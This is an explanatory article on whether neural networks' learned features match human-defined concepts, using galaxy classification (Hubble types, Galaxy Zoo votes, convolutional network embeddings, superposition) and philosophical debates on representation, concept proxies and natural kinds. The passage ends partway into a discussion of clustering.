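# Human-defined concepts and learned features in neural networks

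## Two kinds of feature, with galaxy shape as the example

People describe the world with categories they have agreed on, such as "spiral galaxy", and measurements they have designed, such as a formula for how lopsided a galaxy looks. An artificial neural network, a program that fits millions of adjustable numbers to examples, learns its own ways of describing the same things, which nobody chooses in advance. Researchers in machine learning, philosophy and astronomy have asked whether the two kinds of description match, whether the network's descriptions correspond to anything real, and how anyone could check.

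Galaxy images are convenient for studying this because astronomers have classified galaxies by eye for a century and have written formulas that measure their shape. Volunteers have also labelled hundreds of thousands of images, and several groups have trained networks on them. Much of the relevant theory comes from interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks and deals mostly with language models and everyday photographs.

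### Three meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2022), a study that arranged nearby galaxies on a map by their similarity, uses both in one sentence. It reports that its "feature space", which consists of five quantities given to the algorithm, including stellar mass and colour, "does not discriminate well to cleanly isolate such features", meaning bars and spiral arms. Stellar mass is a feature in the sense of an input variable, a column in a table of data, whereas a bar is a part of the galaxy that exists whether or not anyone makes the table.

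In machine learning, "feature" can also mean something that a network encodes, but researchers use this meaning in two ways. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers sometimes mean a component inside the model, such as a neuron, and sometimes the property of the input that the component stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. Which properties a network represents is therefore a separate research question from which components carry them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several kinds of vehicle that are called features, including single neurons, directions and nodes of circuits.

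There is also no settled definition of a feature's content. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would include "cat plus car". The second, "any property that humans can understand", excludes anything a network might discover before people do. The paper uses the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admits that this is slightly circular.

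A human-defined concept is a category or property that people specify in advance, such as "barred spiral". A measured feature is a number that a human-designed formula computes from the data, such as a galaxy's asymmetry. A learned feature is a property of the input that a network comes to encode through training, without anyone specifying it.

### Galaxy shape from Hubble to Galaxy Zoo

Edwin Hubble published the best-known classification of galaxies in 1926. It separates smooth, rounded elliptical galaxies from disks with spiral arms, and divides the spirals by whether a bar, a straight band of stars, runs through the centre. The scheme is nicknamed the "tuning fork" because its diagram shows the ellipticals as a handle and the two rows of spirals as prongs. Spirals run from Sa to Sc (SBa to SBc if they have a bar), with the central bulge shrinking and the arms opening out along the sequence.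 Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013) note in *Galaxy Zoo 2* that spirals nearer the elliptical end are on average redder, more massive and poorer in gas. Astronomers call the elliptical end "early" and the other "late", though the sequence is not an order in time.

Many galaxies have a faint bar, so Hubble's choice between barred and unbarred describes them poorly. Starting in 1959, Gérard de Vaucouleurs revised the scheme. He added a class between unbarred (SA) and barred (SB), a mark for rings, and spiral stages beyond Sc for ragged disks with almost no bulge. He also gave the stages numbers, called T-types, from −5 for an ordinary elliptical to 10 for an irregular galaxy, which made the categories more like a scale.

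Experts applied such schemes by eye, one galaxy at a time, and the largest expert catalogue that Willett and colleagues mention covers 14,034 galaxies. Galaxy Zoo, a website launched in 2007, let the public do this work. *Galaxy Zoo* (2008) reports more than 40 million classifications by about 100,000 people, covering nearly a million galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Volunteers sorted the galaxies only into broad types. In the successor project, Galaxy Zoo 2, volunteers classified 304,122 of the larger and brighter galaxies using a decision tree with 11 questions and 37 possible answers.

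The first question in the tree is whether the galaxy is simply smooth and rounded, with no sign of a disk. Volunteers who answer "smooth" then say how round it is. Those who answer "features or disk" say whether the disk is edge-on and, if it is not, answer questions about the bar, the spiral arms and the size of the bulge. The last question, for everyone, is whether there is "anything odd". In 14 months, 83,943 volunteers completed the tree 16.3 million times, and the typical galaxy in the main sample received 44 classifications.

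The catalogue records a vote fraction for each answer, which is the number of votes for that answer divided by the number of votes on the question. If 40 people reach the bar question and 30 see a bar, the bar vote fraction is 0.75. People who called the galaxy smooth never reached the question, so they do not count. An even split between "smooth" and "features or disk" may mean that the galaxy has both a strong bulge and a disk, or that the image was blurred and people guessed differently. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021), which presents a later round of the project, advises researchers to keep the full fractions rather than round them into classes. Rounding would classify many barred galaxies as unbarred. In Galaxy Zoo 2, 39% of the galaxies that an expert catalogue lists as barred had a bar vote fraction below one half, mostly because volunteers are less sure of weak bars. Only 6% of the galaxies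 without a bar in that catalogue scored above one half.

Willett and colleagues also adjusted the vote fractions for distance, because fine structure is harder to see in small, dim images. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019) trains networks to predict the raw vote counts instead, because the corrected fractions estimate a galaxy's true shape, which the image may not show. So "barred" can mean either that people see a bar in the image or that the galaxy has one.

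### From pixels to an embedding

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. *Rotation-invariant convolutional neural networks for galaxy morphology prediction* (Dieleman, Willett and Dambre, 2015) describes a network that won a public contest to predict the Galaxy Zoo 2 answers from images. Most of the network's steps are typical of image networks. It crops and shrinks each picture to 69 by 69 pixels, then cuts out 16 views of 45 by 45 pixels, some turned or mirrored. The same weights process every view, because turning a galaxy does not change its type.

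Each view goes through four convolutional layers, each with a set of filters. A filter in the first layer is a 6-by-6 grid of weights for each colour. The network slides the filter across the view. At every position, it multiplies each pixel by the weight over it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU). The result is a map of where the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, occurs in the view. After most of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which shrinks the map and makes small shifts of the galaxy matter less. Filters in the second layer slide over these maps, so they respond to combinations of edges, and filters in later layers respond to larger arrangements.

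The network then joins the maps from all 16 views, and two further layers condense them, each into 2,048 numbers. A final layer turns these into 37 values, one per answer, which the network rescales into probabilities. Leaving aside the sliding and pooling, the basic operation of a layer is

$$x_n = f(W_n x_{n-1} + b_n),$$

where $x_{n-1}$ is the list of numbers that comes in, $W_n$ holds the weights, $b_n$ the constants, and $f$ is ReLU or another simple function.

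At a given layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers called the image's embedding. The embedding is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a "direction" in an embedding is a direction in that space.

All of the roughly 42 million weights start out random. Training runs galaxy images through the network, measures the error $e$ between the 37 outputs and the volunteers' answers, and moves each weight a small step towards a lower error: $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\partial e/\partial W$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Dieleman and colleagues specified the 37 targets, but the 2,048 numbers and the filters beneath them came from this process of reducing the error. Features learned this way can include ones that people didn't want. The contest's organisers had picked the galaxies so that colour would not stand in for shape, yet predictions got considerably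 worse when Dieleman and colleagues removed the colour. The colours in these pictures are artificial, made for human viewers, but they correlate with shape, and the network used that correlation. Dieleman and colleagues also say that such a network models how the crowd would classify an image, which may differ from the galaxy's true shape.

Earlier programs started from measured features. *The Dawes Review 10* (Huertas-Company and Lanusse, 2022) reports that these programs reached only moderate accuracy, especially on details such as bars and arms, which correlate weakly with those measurements. Networks that learn their own features did much better, but their features no longer had a direct link to physical properties.

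In supervised learning, a network trains on human labels, while in self-supervised learning the target comes from the image itself. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, compare a network of each kind on images from the Euclid space telescope. The supervised network, Zoobot, trained on about a million galaxies that volunteers had labelled in images from four other telescopes, and then on 170,000 labelled Euclid galaxies. The self-supervised network, a masked autoencoder, trained on 3 million unlabelled Euclid images. During training, Wu and Walmsley hid 90% of each image, in patches of 8 by 8 pixels, and scored the network on how well it filled in the hidden patches. Zoobot's embedding has 640 numbers, and the autoencoder's has 384.

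The two networks' embeddings hold different information because the networks were trained on different targets. Zoobot's error falls when its embedding captures properties that help to predict volunteers' answers. The masked autoencoder's error depends on everything in the image, including its flaws, and the directions that Wu and Walmsley extracted from its embedding responded mainly to saturated stars, stray reflections and other imaging artifacts. Removing human labels therefore doesn't by itself make a network's features describe the galaxy better, even though it frees them from the volunteers' categories.

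### Three features in two neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so we can't interpret an embedding by matching each number in it to one property. One explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which the layer stores more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to record three properties of a galaxy, namely a bar, a ring and a dust lane (a dark band of dust). Each property has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0) for the bar, (−½, √3/2) for the ring and (−½, −√3/2) for the dust lane. The embedding is the sum of the directions for the properties present. The readout for a property multiplies the embedding by that property's direction entry by entry, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

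| The galaxy has | Values of the two neurons | Raw readings: bar, ring, dust lane | Readings after zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bar | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| a bar and a ring | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a galaxy has only one of the three properties, that property is recovered exactly. If it has two, the right two are recovered, but at half strength. If it has all three, the directions cancel, and no method of reading can tell that galaxy from one with none of them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this triangle in general form. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses it to store red, green and blue in two numbers, so a dark red and a medium salmon land on the same point.

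The arrangement therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements on their own during training. They trained small networks to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They judged it very unclear how far this carries over to large networks.

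If it does carry over, single neurons are the wrong place to look for features. The first neuron in the example holds the value "bar, minus half of ring, minus half of dust lane", which astronomers have no name for. Interpretability researchers therefore use tools such as sparse autoencoders to search embeddings for directions. A direction or unit found this way is called an extracted feature. But a neuron that mixes properties does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two features on perpendicular directions. Rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

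### One galaxy, three descriptions

One row of the Galaxy Zoo 2 catalogue has the coordinates of M95, a bright barred spiral in the constellation Leo. Forty-four volunteers classified it, and one called it smooth, which gives a raw vote fraction of 0.023 for that answer. The project gives less weight to volunteers who rarely agree with others. This person's vote counted for about a tenth of a normal one, so the weighted fraction is 0.002. Following the most popular answer at each step of the question tree gives the code SBc?t, which means a disk with a bar, a "just noticeable" bulge, and tightly wound arms that volunteers could not count.

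De Vaucouleurs's system classifies M95 as SB(r)b. The two descriptions agree on the bar. They differ by a letter on the stage, but this matters little because Willett and colleagues warn that their letters, which record only the bulge, match Hubble's only roughly. The volunteers' code also lacks the ring, (r). In the decision tree, volunteers can choose "ring" only after saying that something about the galaxy is odd, and most did not say so about M95. Willett and colleagues found that this design misses most inner rings, so human-defined concepts also depend on the order of the questions.

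A second description of M95 consists of measured features. *A New Non-Parametric Approach to Galaxy Morphological Classification* (Lotz, Primack and Madau, 2004) compares five of them. Concentration measures how tightly the light gathers at the centre, asymmetry how much remains after subtracting the image turned by 180 degrees, and clumpiness how much small-scale structure there is. The Gini coefficient, borrowed from economics, is 0 if every pixel is equally bright and 1 if a single pixel has all the light. M20 reflects how far from the centre the brightest fifth of the light lies. None of the five measures whether a galaxy has a bar. A straight bar through the centre looks the same after half a turn, so M95's most obvious trait adds almost nothing to its asymmetry. The asymmetry comes mostly from features with no match on the opposite side, such as a patch of young stars.

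An advantage of measured features is that two people who apply the same procedure to the same image get the same result. Someone still has to decide which pixels belong to the galaxy, and Lotz and colleagues note that including empty sky raises the Gini coefficient. Among nearby galaxies, they found that these measurements follow Hubble's sequence fairly closely. Early types have high concentration and Gini values and low M20, while late spirals show the reverse.

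The third description is an embedding. For M95's picture, the layer before the output in Dieleman and colleagues' network produces 2,048 numbers. Zoobot would give 640, and the masked autoencoder 384. The numbers are unlabelled, and training the same network again from another random start would give a different list for the same picture. If the network predicts the bar votes well, information about the bar must be somewhere in the 2,048 numbers, because the final layer has no other input, but looking at the list does not reveal where.

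### What to ask of a learned feature

Suppose an analyst finds a direction in that embedding along which M95 and other barred galaxies lie further out than unbarred ones. Does this learned feature match a human-defined concept? Does it match a property that galaxies have regardless of how people classify them? Does the network use it, so that changing it would change the output?

Definitions in the field tend to combine these questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure in the network that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. This definition includes a human concept and a causal role, but not whether the concept is a good one. Shi and colleagues divide the evidence into six levels. The lowest requires only that some method can read the feature from the embedding, and a much higher one requires that intervening on the feature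 changes behaviour in the expected way. The answer to any one of the three questions can be yes while the answers to the other two are no, as some examples from galaxies show.

A direction in a network's embeddings can match a human-defined concept even if it doesn't track what is physically happening and the network doesn't use it. Willett and colleagues report that volunteers tend to vote "merger" when two galaxies at very different distances lie almost on the same line of sight. A direction that follows those votes matches the concept as people apply it, although no merger is taking place. The network might not use the direction either. The final layer of Dieleman and colleagues' network computes 37 weighted sums of 2,048 numbers, so at least 2,048 − 37 = 2,011 independent directions have no effect on any of the sums. If the merger signal lay along one of these, a probe (a simple model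 trained to predict a concept from embeddings) could still read it, but erasing it would leave all 37 answers unchanged.

A feature can also match something in the world that no scheme includes. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, might encode a chemical structure that matters for folding but that no chemist has described. Wu and Walmsley extracted a more modest example, a direction for elliptical galaxies with bluer companions, which is a visible pattern outside the Galaxy Zoo tree. If such a direction were among the 2,011, it would represent a real pattern that has no name, and it would not affect the answers.

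The first neuron of the triangle is an example of something the network uses that doesn't match a human-defined concept. Its value is bar minus half of ring minus half of dust lane, a combination that belongs to no classification and corresponds to no single property of a galaxy. Yet the reading for "bar" comes entirely from that neuron, so setting it to zero removes the bar from the output.

One could object to this last case that bars, rings and dust lanes are real, so any sum of them is also a real quantity. Whether that is enough depends on what a concept or feature needs in order to correspond to something in the world, and experiments on networks cannot settle that on their own.

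## Philosophical arguments about what concepts and learned features refer to

### Empty concepts and missed targets

Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and physicists once treated heat as a fluid called caloric. Neither substance exists, so both concepts are empty, meaning that nothing in the world corresponds to them. In *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (2025), the philosopher Ioannis Votsis suggests that features in machine learning cannot be empty in this way.

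Votsis's reason is that features are measurable by definition. Scientists can reason about caloric without measuring it directly, so it may turn out not to exist. A feature such as a galaxy's brightness always has a value obtained from data. Votsis holds that once scientists turn a concept into a measurable variable, they can be sure that it refers to something real. The variable may still measure something other than what they intended, which Votsis calls mistargeting. For example, the "merger" votes for two galaxies that happen to lie on the same line of sight reflect how close together the galaxies appear in the image. This is a real property, but the question was about collisions.

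One of Votsis's examples is a problem for this argument. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle, the deferent. That centre moves at a constant angular speed as seen from a point called the equant. Votsis lists the equant, epicycles and deferents among the empty concepts, yet astronomers gave the angular speed about the equant a number and used it to predict where planets would appear. One could reply that they measured only the planets' positions in the sky and calculated the rest from the theory. That seems right, but then measurability guarantees only that the recorded quantity is real, and people's interpretation of it can still be empty.

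Votsis doesn't apply the argument to the neurons inside a network, because he finds features easier to compare with concepts when they are variables in a dataset. By "features" he means input variables and the new variables that methods such as autoencoders extract from the data. This boundary is not very sharp, because an autoencoder is itself a neural network, and its compressed description of an image consists of the values of hidden neurons.

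In one respect the argument fits hidden neurons even better than input variables, since a computer can calculate a neuron's value exactly for any image. The first neuron in the triangle example mixes bars, rings and dust lanes. Galaxies differ in that mixture, and a sum of real properties is itself a real quantity. But this standard is far too easy to meet. A neuron in an untrained network, with random weights, also computes an exact quantity from each image. Even a neuron that outputs zero for every image is measurable, although it doesn't distinguish between galaxies. Votsis says a good concept should also trace "the contours of natural categories relatively faithfully", so that people can use it to predict and change things. Nothing about the triangle neuron suggests that it does this.

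Mistargeting also works differently inside a network. A measurement can miss its target only if someone had a target in mind. Astronomers designed the asymmetry formula to measure lopsidedness, but nobody decided what a particular hidden neuron should measure, so the neuron itself cannot mistarget. An analyst who labels the neuron "bar" gives it a target, and the label mistargets if the neuron actually responds to stray reflections in the telescope.

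A label can also be empty. An analyst might find a direction that follows de Vaucouleurs's T-types and, misled by the words "early" and "late", label it "time since the galaxy stopped being an elliptical". Hubble's sequence is not an order in time, so the label would refer to a process that doesn't happen, though the direction would still track real differences in shape. Votsis's claim about features therefore holds for the numbers inside a network, but not for the meanings people assign to them, which are what interpretability researchers publish.

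A feature may be useful even if its label refers to nothing. Votsis points out that caloric theorists were right that bodies expand when heated and contract when cooled. They attributed the expansion to caloric particles repelling one another, whereas modern physics attributes it to the motion of ordinary particles. Physicists kept the relation between heating and expansion after they abandoned caloric, and a wrongly labelled direction could likewise still support good predictions.

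Votsis also discusses concepts that refer to something real but cover the wrong things. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and Moon as planets and left out the Earth, and later astronomers corrected the list. He proposes that machine learning researchers adjust features similarly, through "feature expansion" and "feature contraction", but he doesn't give a procedure. Sometimes the correction needs information that was never available to the network. For example, to remove chance alignments from a "merger" direction, an analyst would need the galaxies' distances, which may not be clear from the image.

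### Functional stand-ins for concepts

If errors come from the labels, it matters how closely a feature must resemble a concept to deserve its name. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) starts from a deliberately modest account of concepts, because a demanding one would rule out networks from the outset. Some animals have concepts in this modest sense. Boge cites the philosopher Camp's example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems to have ideas of individuals and of roles, and to combine them in different ways. Boge's other example is Alex, a parrot that could say whether two objects had the same colour or the same shape, even objects he had never seen before.

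Boge takes from Newen and Bartels the view that nobody can have just one concept. Having the concept "red" requires also having the concept of a contrasting colour, and concepts of two contrasting properties of another sort, such as "round" and "square", which can combine with the colours but not with each other. Boge concludes that concepts are fairly stable, revisable representations that are connected to other meaningful representations and help to explain what an animal or person can do. They also have to work when the thing they represent is absent.

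Boge doubts that networks meet even these criteria, partly because some philosophers tie mental representation to consciousness, of which he sees little evidence in networks. He puts more weight on how concepts grow. A biology student who has only heard the word "epigenetics" can keep connecting it to new topics for years. Boge thinks that training a network to minimise one fixed error is probably not enough to produce this flexibility. An astronomer who has the concept of a bar can apply it to a computer simulation or wonder how bars form, whereas the network of Dieleman and colleagues can only use its information about bars to produce 37 numbers.

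Boge therefore credits networks with something less, which he calls a functional concept proxy. The definition depends on a set of tasks, $T$. Something in the network is a functional concept proxy relative to $T$ if

- in every task in $T$, it plays all the same causal roles as a concept would, and
- in some task outside $T$, it does not.

This definition is permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", and that a regression formula with a term for socio-economic status has a proxy for that status, because people built these proxies in. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves.

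Boge's evidence for the causal roles comes from David Bau and colleagues, who studied a network that generates pictures. They found neurons whose activity matched the trees in the pictures, and the trees disappeared as they set more of these neurons to zero. Other neurons produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that a person would never learn a connection between beds and violet smudges. If smudges are as meaningful to the network as beds, he doubts that anything is meaningful to it.

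In this case the evidence seems weaker than Boge suggests. The pictures got better when Bau and colleagues switched off the smudge neurons, so whatever produced the beds apparently didn't depend on them. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, support Boge more strongly. In a well-known case, a network recognised a panda in a picture, but after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice, it identified the animal as a gibbon with even greater confidence. Boge compares this to a police officer who fails to recognise a fugitive because of a little make-up. The second condition of his definition describes such failures.

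A network can have a functional concept proxy even if the concept doesn't refer to anything. If a believer in caloric had labelled thousands of objects by how much caloric they contained, a network trained on those labels could develop a proxy for caloric, even though caloric doesn't exist. The definition of a functional concept proxy covers whether a feature matches a human concept and whether the network uses the feature, but not whether the concept is a good one.

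### When a network succeeds for reasons nobody understands

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until an investigation showed that he was reacting to subtle cues from his trainer. Machine learning researchers use his name for networks that succeed through shortcuts, which stop working outside the training and test data. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network relies on features that are present across large amounts of data and very useful for prediction, but people have no concept for them. Scientists would then have successful predictions without being able to explain them.

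Boge supports this possibility with two cases from physics. In the first, Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions, which it had to compress into three neurons. They did not give the network the damping constant, which describes how quickly the swing dies away, or the spring constant, which describes the force that pulls the pendulum back. After training, one neuron still varied with the damping constant and another with the spring constant, while the third was barely active.

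In the second case, Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, and tested whether the network relied on the particle's mass, which physicists can calculate from the measured quantities. They counted how often each value of the mass occurred and weighted each collision by one divided by the count for its value. This made all values equally common, so the network could no longer use the mass to recognise the particle. The network then did no better than guessing for one version of the particle, but still did somewhat better for another until Chang and colleagues also removed a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons fly off.

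These cases show that networks can find useful quantities that nobody gave them. But none is an Actually Smart Hans, because physicists already had names for all of the quantities. Boge still considers it entirely likely that one will turn up, since he takes the evidence to show that networks often describe data in ways that are fruitful but quite different from ours. He acknowledges that SciNet was easy to interpret only because the researchers knew which variables to plot the neurons against. If a neuron followed an unknown quantity, researchers would have nothing to plot it against, so the problem would be hard to notice.

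Researchers may be able to tell that a network is using a feature even if they can't name it. When Chang and colleagues removed the mass, the network still had some success, which showed that it was using something else. Astronomers could run a similar test on a network that predicts how much gas galaxies contain from their images. If they removed the information in colour, concentration, asymmetry and every other measured feature they could think of, and the network still made good predictions, it would have to be using something outside their list. They would then need images from a different telescope to check whether this was a property of galaxies or a Clever Hans cue in the original images.

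The definition is also hard to apply to Actually Smart Hans cases. A functional concept proxy has to play the same causal roles as a concept, but in these cases no person has the relevant concept. Boge allows for tasks in which a network succeeds and people fail, and he mentions features that would need a new concept to match them. We would then have to compare a neuron with a concept that someone might have in the future, and it is hard to see how to test whether the two play the same causal roles.

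Boge adds that proxies make the problem worse. He argues that a system with real concepts could teach people what it had found, but he expected explanations from systems without them to be unreliable. His example was PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, and this part of the argument is more dated than the rest. It still applies to networks that classify galaxies, which don't produce explanations.

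### The dispute over whether networks represent their targets

A network's success may be evidence that it has captured something real. Scientific realists have long argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, argue that a version of this applies to systems such as the protein program AlphaFold2. On this view, the system predicts well because it accurately represents important aspects of its target. But if the success is limited to familiar data, a hidden cue can explain it, as with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' body language. The argument is more convincing when a network does well on cases that differ from its training data in ways that would remove such cues.

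It also assumes that networks can represent things like proteins or galaxies, which philosophers dispute. Part of the confusion comes from the word "representation", for which *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes a functional sense from a relational one. In the functional sense, common in AI research and neuroscience, a representation is a pattern of activity that affects what a system does, and networks obviously have those. In the relational sense, common in philosophy of science, a model represents a target if it stands in the right relation to it, for instance because the model's parts correspond to the target's parts. Whether networks represent anything in the relational sense is much less clear.

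Boge is sceptical about the second sense. When physicists write down a model of an oscillating system, they assign a meaning to each term, such as the mass or the strength of the spring, but researchers don't do this with a network's weights. He allows that the whole network, considered as one function from inputs to outputs, might represent some aspects of the system the data came from, but he regards this as a rather limited kind of representation.

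Emily Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2023), responds that scientists already learn from models that look nothing like the world. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. The board ends up segregated even when the rule lets pieces stay in fairly mixed neighbourhoods. The model omits features of real cities such as moving costs and institutional racism, but it still supports the claim that mild preferences for similar neighbours make a city susceptible to segregation.

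Sullivan draws on the philosopher James Nguyen's account, in which a model represents its target if a key translates facts about the model into true claims about the target. The model doesn't have to be similar to the target. Inverting the colours of a photograph makes it less similar to the person in it, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it. Sullivan applies this to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, from pictures that its developers had shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. The shrunken pictures are less like skin, but they still represent skin as long as people know how to interpret them. The same is true of the shrunken galaxy pictures that Dieleman and colleagues used.

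Sullivan says that translating the inside of a network probably takes two steps. An interpretability method first turns the weights into understandable features, and a second key then connects these features to the phenomenon. In the melanoma case, this might show that certain differences in pigment indicate a raised chance of cancer. She also uses this account to reply to Boge that individual weights may well be meaningless, but the network can still represent its target if higher-level facts about it, such as which features contributed most to a decision, can be translated into claims about the world.

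The comparison with Schelling's model overlooks the fact that nobody wrote the rules a trained network follows. Schelling wrote the rules of the checkerboard, so he knew which mechanism produced the result. Sullivan acknowledges that the key may be unknown for a trained network. She also thinks that most networks have considerable "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence from outside the model that connects it to the phenomenon. Until researchers supply that evidence, they can learn from a network only how the phenomenon could work.

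Duede agrees that networks are highly idealised models, but draws a more restrictive conclusion. The input and output layers represent the target because people have assigned meanings to them, such as pixel brightness or the share of votes for a bar. For the layers in between, Duede finds no good reason to think individual neurons represent aspects of the target. Because later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, researchers often infer that the network builds complex concepts out of simple ones. Duede objects that combining functions is not the same as combining meanings, so the inference works only if the earlier layers already represented something, which is what the researchers are trying to show.

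A second objection is that a neuron's role isn't stable. Changing the training data slightly, or training again, changes what every neuron contributes, so Duede sees no reason to expect a neuron to have a fixed meaning. Superposition also gives reason to doubt that single neurons have fixed meanings. The argument is less persuasive about directions in an embedding, which could reappear in a retrained network even if every neuron changed. Some researchers go further and hypothesise that different networks converge on the same representation. Duede's argument doesn't settle whether they do, which is a question for experiments.

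### Kieval's case for building theory into the network

Phillip Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), thinks that Sullivan is right to emphasise interpretation, but that scientists who use networks don't do the interpreting that her account requires. Kieval considers two families of theories. Substantive theories hold that a model represents its target because of a relation between them, such as similarity, which scientists establish by matching parts of the model to parts of the target. With networks, scientists mostly skip this step. They run the calculation and accept the prediction, an inference that Kieval reduces to a "bare form":

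> The model says that P. Therefore, C.

Here C is a claim about the target. If the network outputs a bar vote fraction of 0.8, an astronomer infers that the galaxy probably has a bar, without considering what any neuron stands for. Kieval concludes that substantive theories must deny that networks represent their targets.

Under deflationary theories, which have weaker requirements, a model represents something if scientists are justified in using it to draw conclusions about that thing. In one such theory, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord break this justification down into five requirements. For a network that classifies galaxies, these would be roughly as follows.

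| Requirement | What it would involve for a galaxy network | Kieval's verdict on typical networks |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Calculating a prediction from the image | Met |
| Characterisation | Saying what the parts of the network mean in terms of galaxies | Generally missing |
| Relevance | Showing that the network, with its simplifications, can answer the question | Can be met through choices of data and design |
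| Measurement | Justifying how the input data were chosen and collected | Can be met through sampling and choice of inputs |
| No defeaters | Having no facts that undermine the conclusion | No separate verdict |

In Kieval's view, Sullivan's examples of idealisation help with relevance, but nothing in ordinary practice supplies the characterisation. Philosophers could drop the characterisation requirement and count any use of one thing to draw conclusions about another as representation, but Kieval worries that "representation" would then mean very little.

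Kieval's solution is to look at how researchers design networks. AlphaFold2's designers built in the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Distances between the parts of a real protein must obey this rule, so the network's estimates should too. Kieval calls such constraints "indirect characterisation". They give scientists some reason to expect that the network has learned real structure, though later evidence could overturn that expectation, and they don't reveal what individual neurons mean. Scientists have weaker grounds to expect the same of a network without such constraints.

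The galaxy network of Dieleman and colleagues shares weights across rotated and mirrored views. This builds in knowledge about galaxies and gives some reason to trust that the network's features are not mere products of orientation. But the shared weights did not prevent the network from relying on colour. A theoretical constraint supports only the claims it bears on, so Kieval's distinction between generic and theory-based networks is probably better applied to individual claims than to a whole network.

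Kieval also argues that common interpretability methods are "directed at the wrong target". These include linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of an embedding's values predicts a property, and activation patching, which replaces some of a network's internal values to see how its output changes. According to Kieval, such methods are meant to show that a network uses information about some property, which explains the network but not necessarily the world. Duede similarly distinguishes "model-directed" from "world-directed" interpretation, and warns that researchers move from one to the other without noticing.

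This argument understates what a probe can reveal. Suppose a probe predicts the gas content of galaxies it has never seen, using embeddings computed only from their images. The images must then contain information about gas, because the embeddings have no other source. That is a fact about galaxies and how they look, and it would remain true without the network. The probe doesn't explain why gas content and appearance are related, so Kieval seems right that scientists still need a theory for that.

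Successfully predicting volunteers' votes with the probe connects the embedding to human judgments, while predicting something that astronomers measured with another instrument connects it more directly to the galaxies. The second result is the kind of outside evidence that Sullivan asks for to reduce link uncertainty, and a network without theoretical constraints could supply it too. Kieval's constraints give a reason for confidence before such checks, and are most valuable where the checks are difficult.

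### Clusters and natural kinds

A feature that corresponds to something may or may not divide the world in a way that doesn't depend on us. Philosophers call a group a natural kind if it reflects the structure of nature rather than human interests. Water, understood as H₂O, is a standard example. Natural kinds should also support generalisation, so that learning something about some members gives good reason to expect it of the others.

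A network's success at learning human labels can't show that the labels pick out natural kinds. In *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning*, Zina Ward (2026) makes this point about the debate over whether there are male and female brains, which she argues are not natural kinds. She warns against confusing supervised classification with scientific classification. Likewise, if a network perfectly predicted volunteers' votes on whether galaxies have bars, that would show that the images contain whatever the volunteers respond to, but not whether barred galaxies are a natural kind. Ward is more hopeful about some unsupervised methods, which don't use labels, provided researchers use them cautiously.

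Clustering is the unsupervised method that philosophers have debated most in this connection. A common version, k-means, takes a list of numbers for each object and a chosen number of groups, $k$. It looks for $k$ central points that make

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - c_i \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $x_i$ is the position of object $i$ and $c_i$ is the central point nearest to it. Each object belongs to the group of its nearest central point. Another version, hierarchical clustering, splits groups into smaller groups, as in a family tree.

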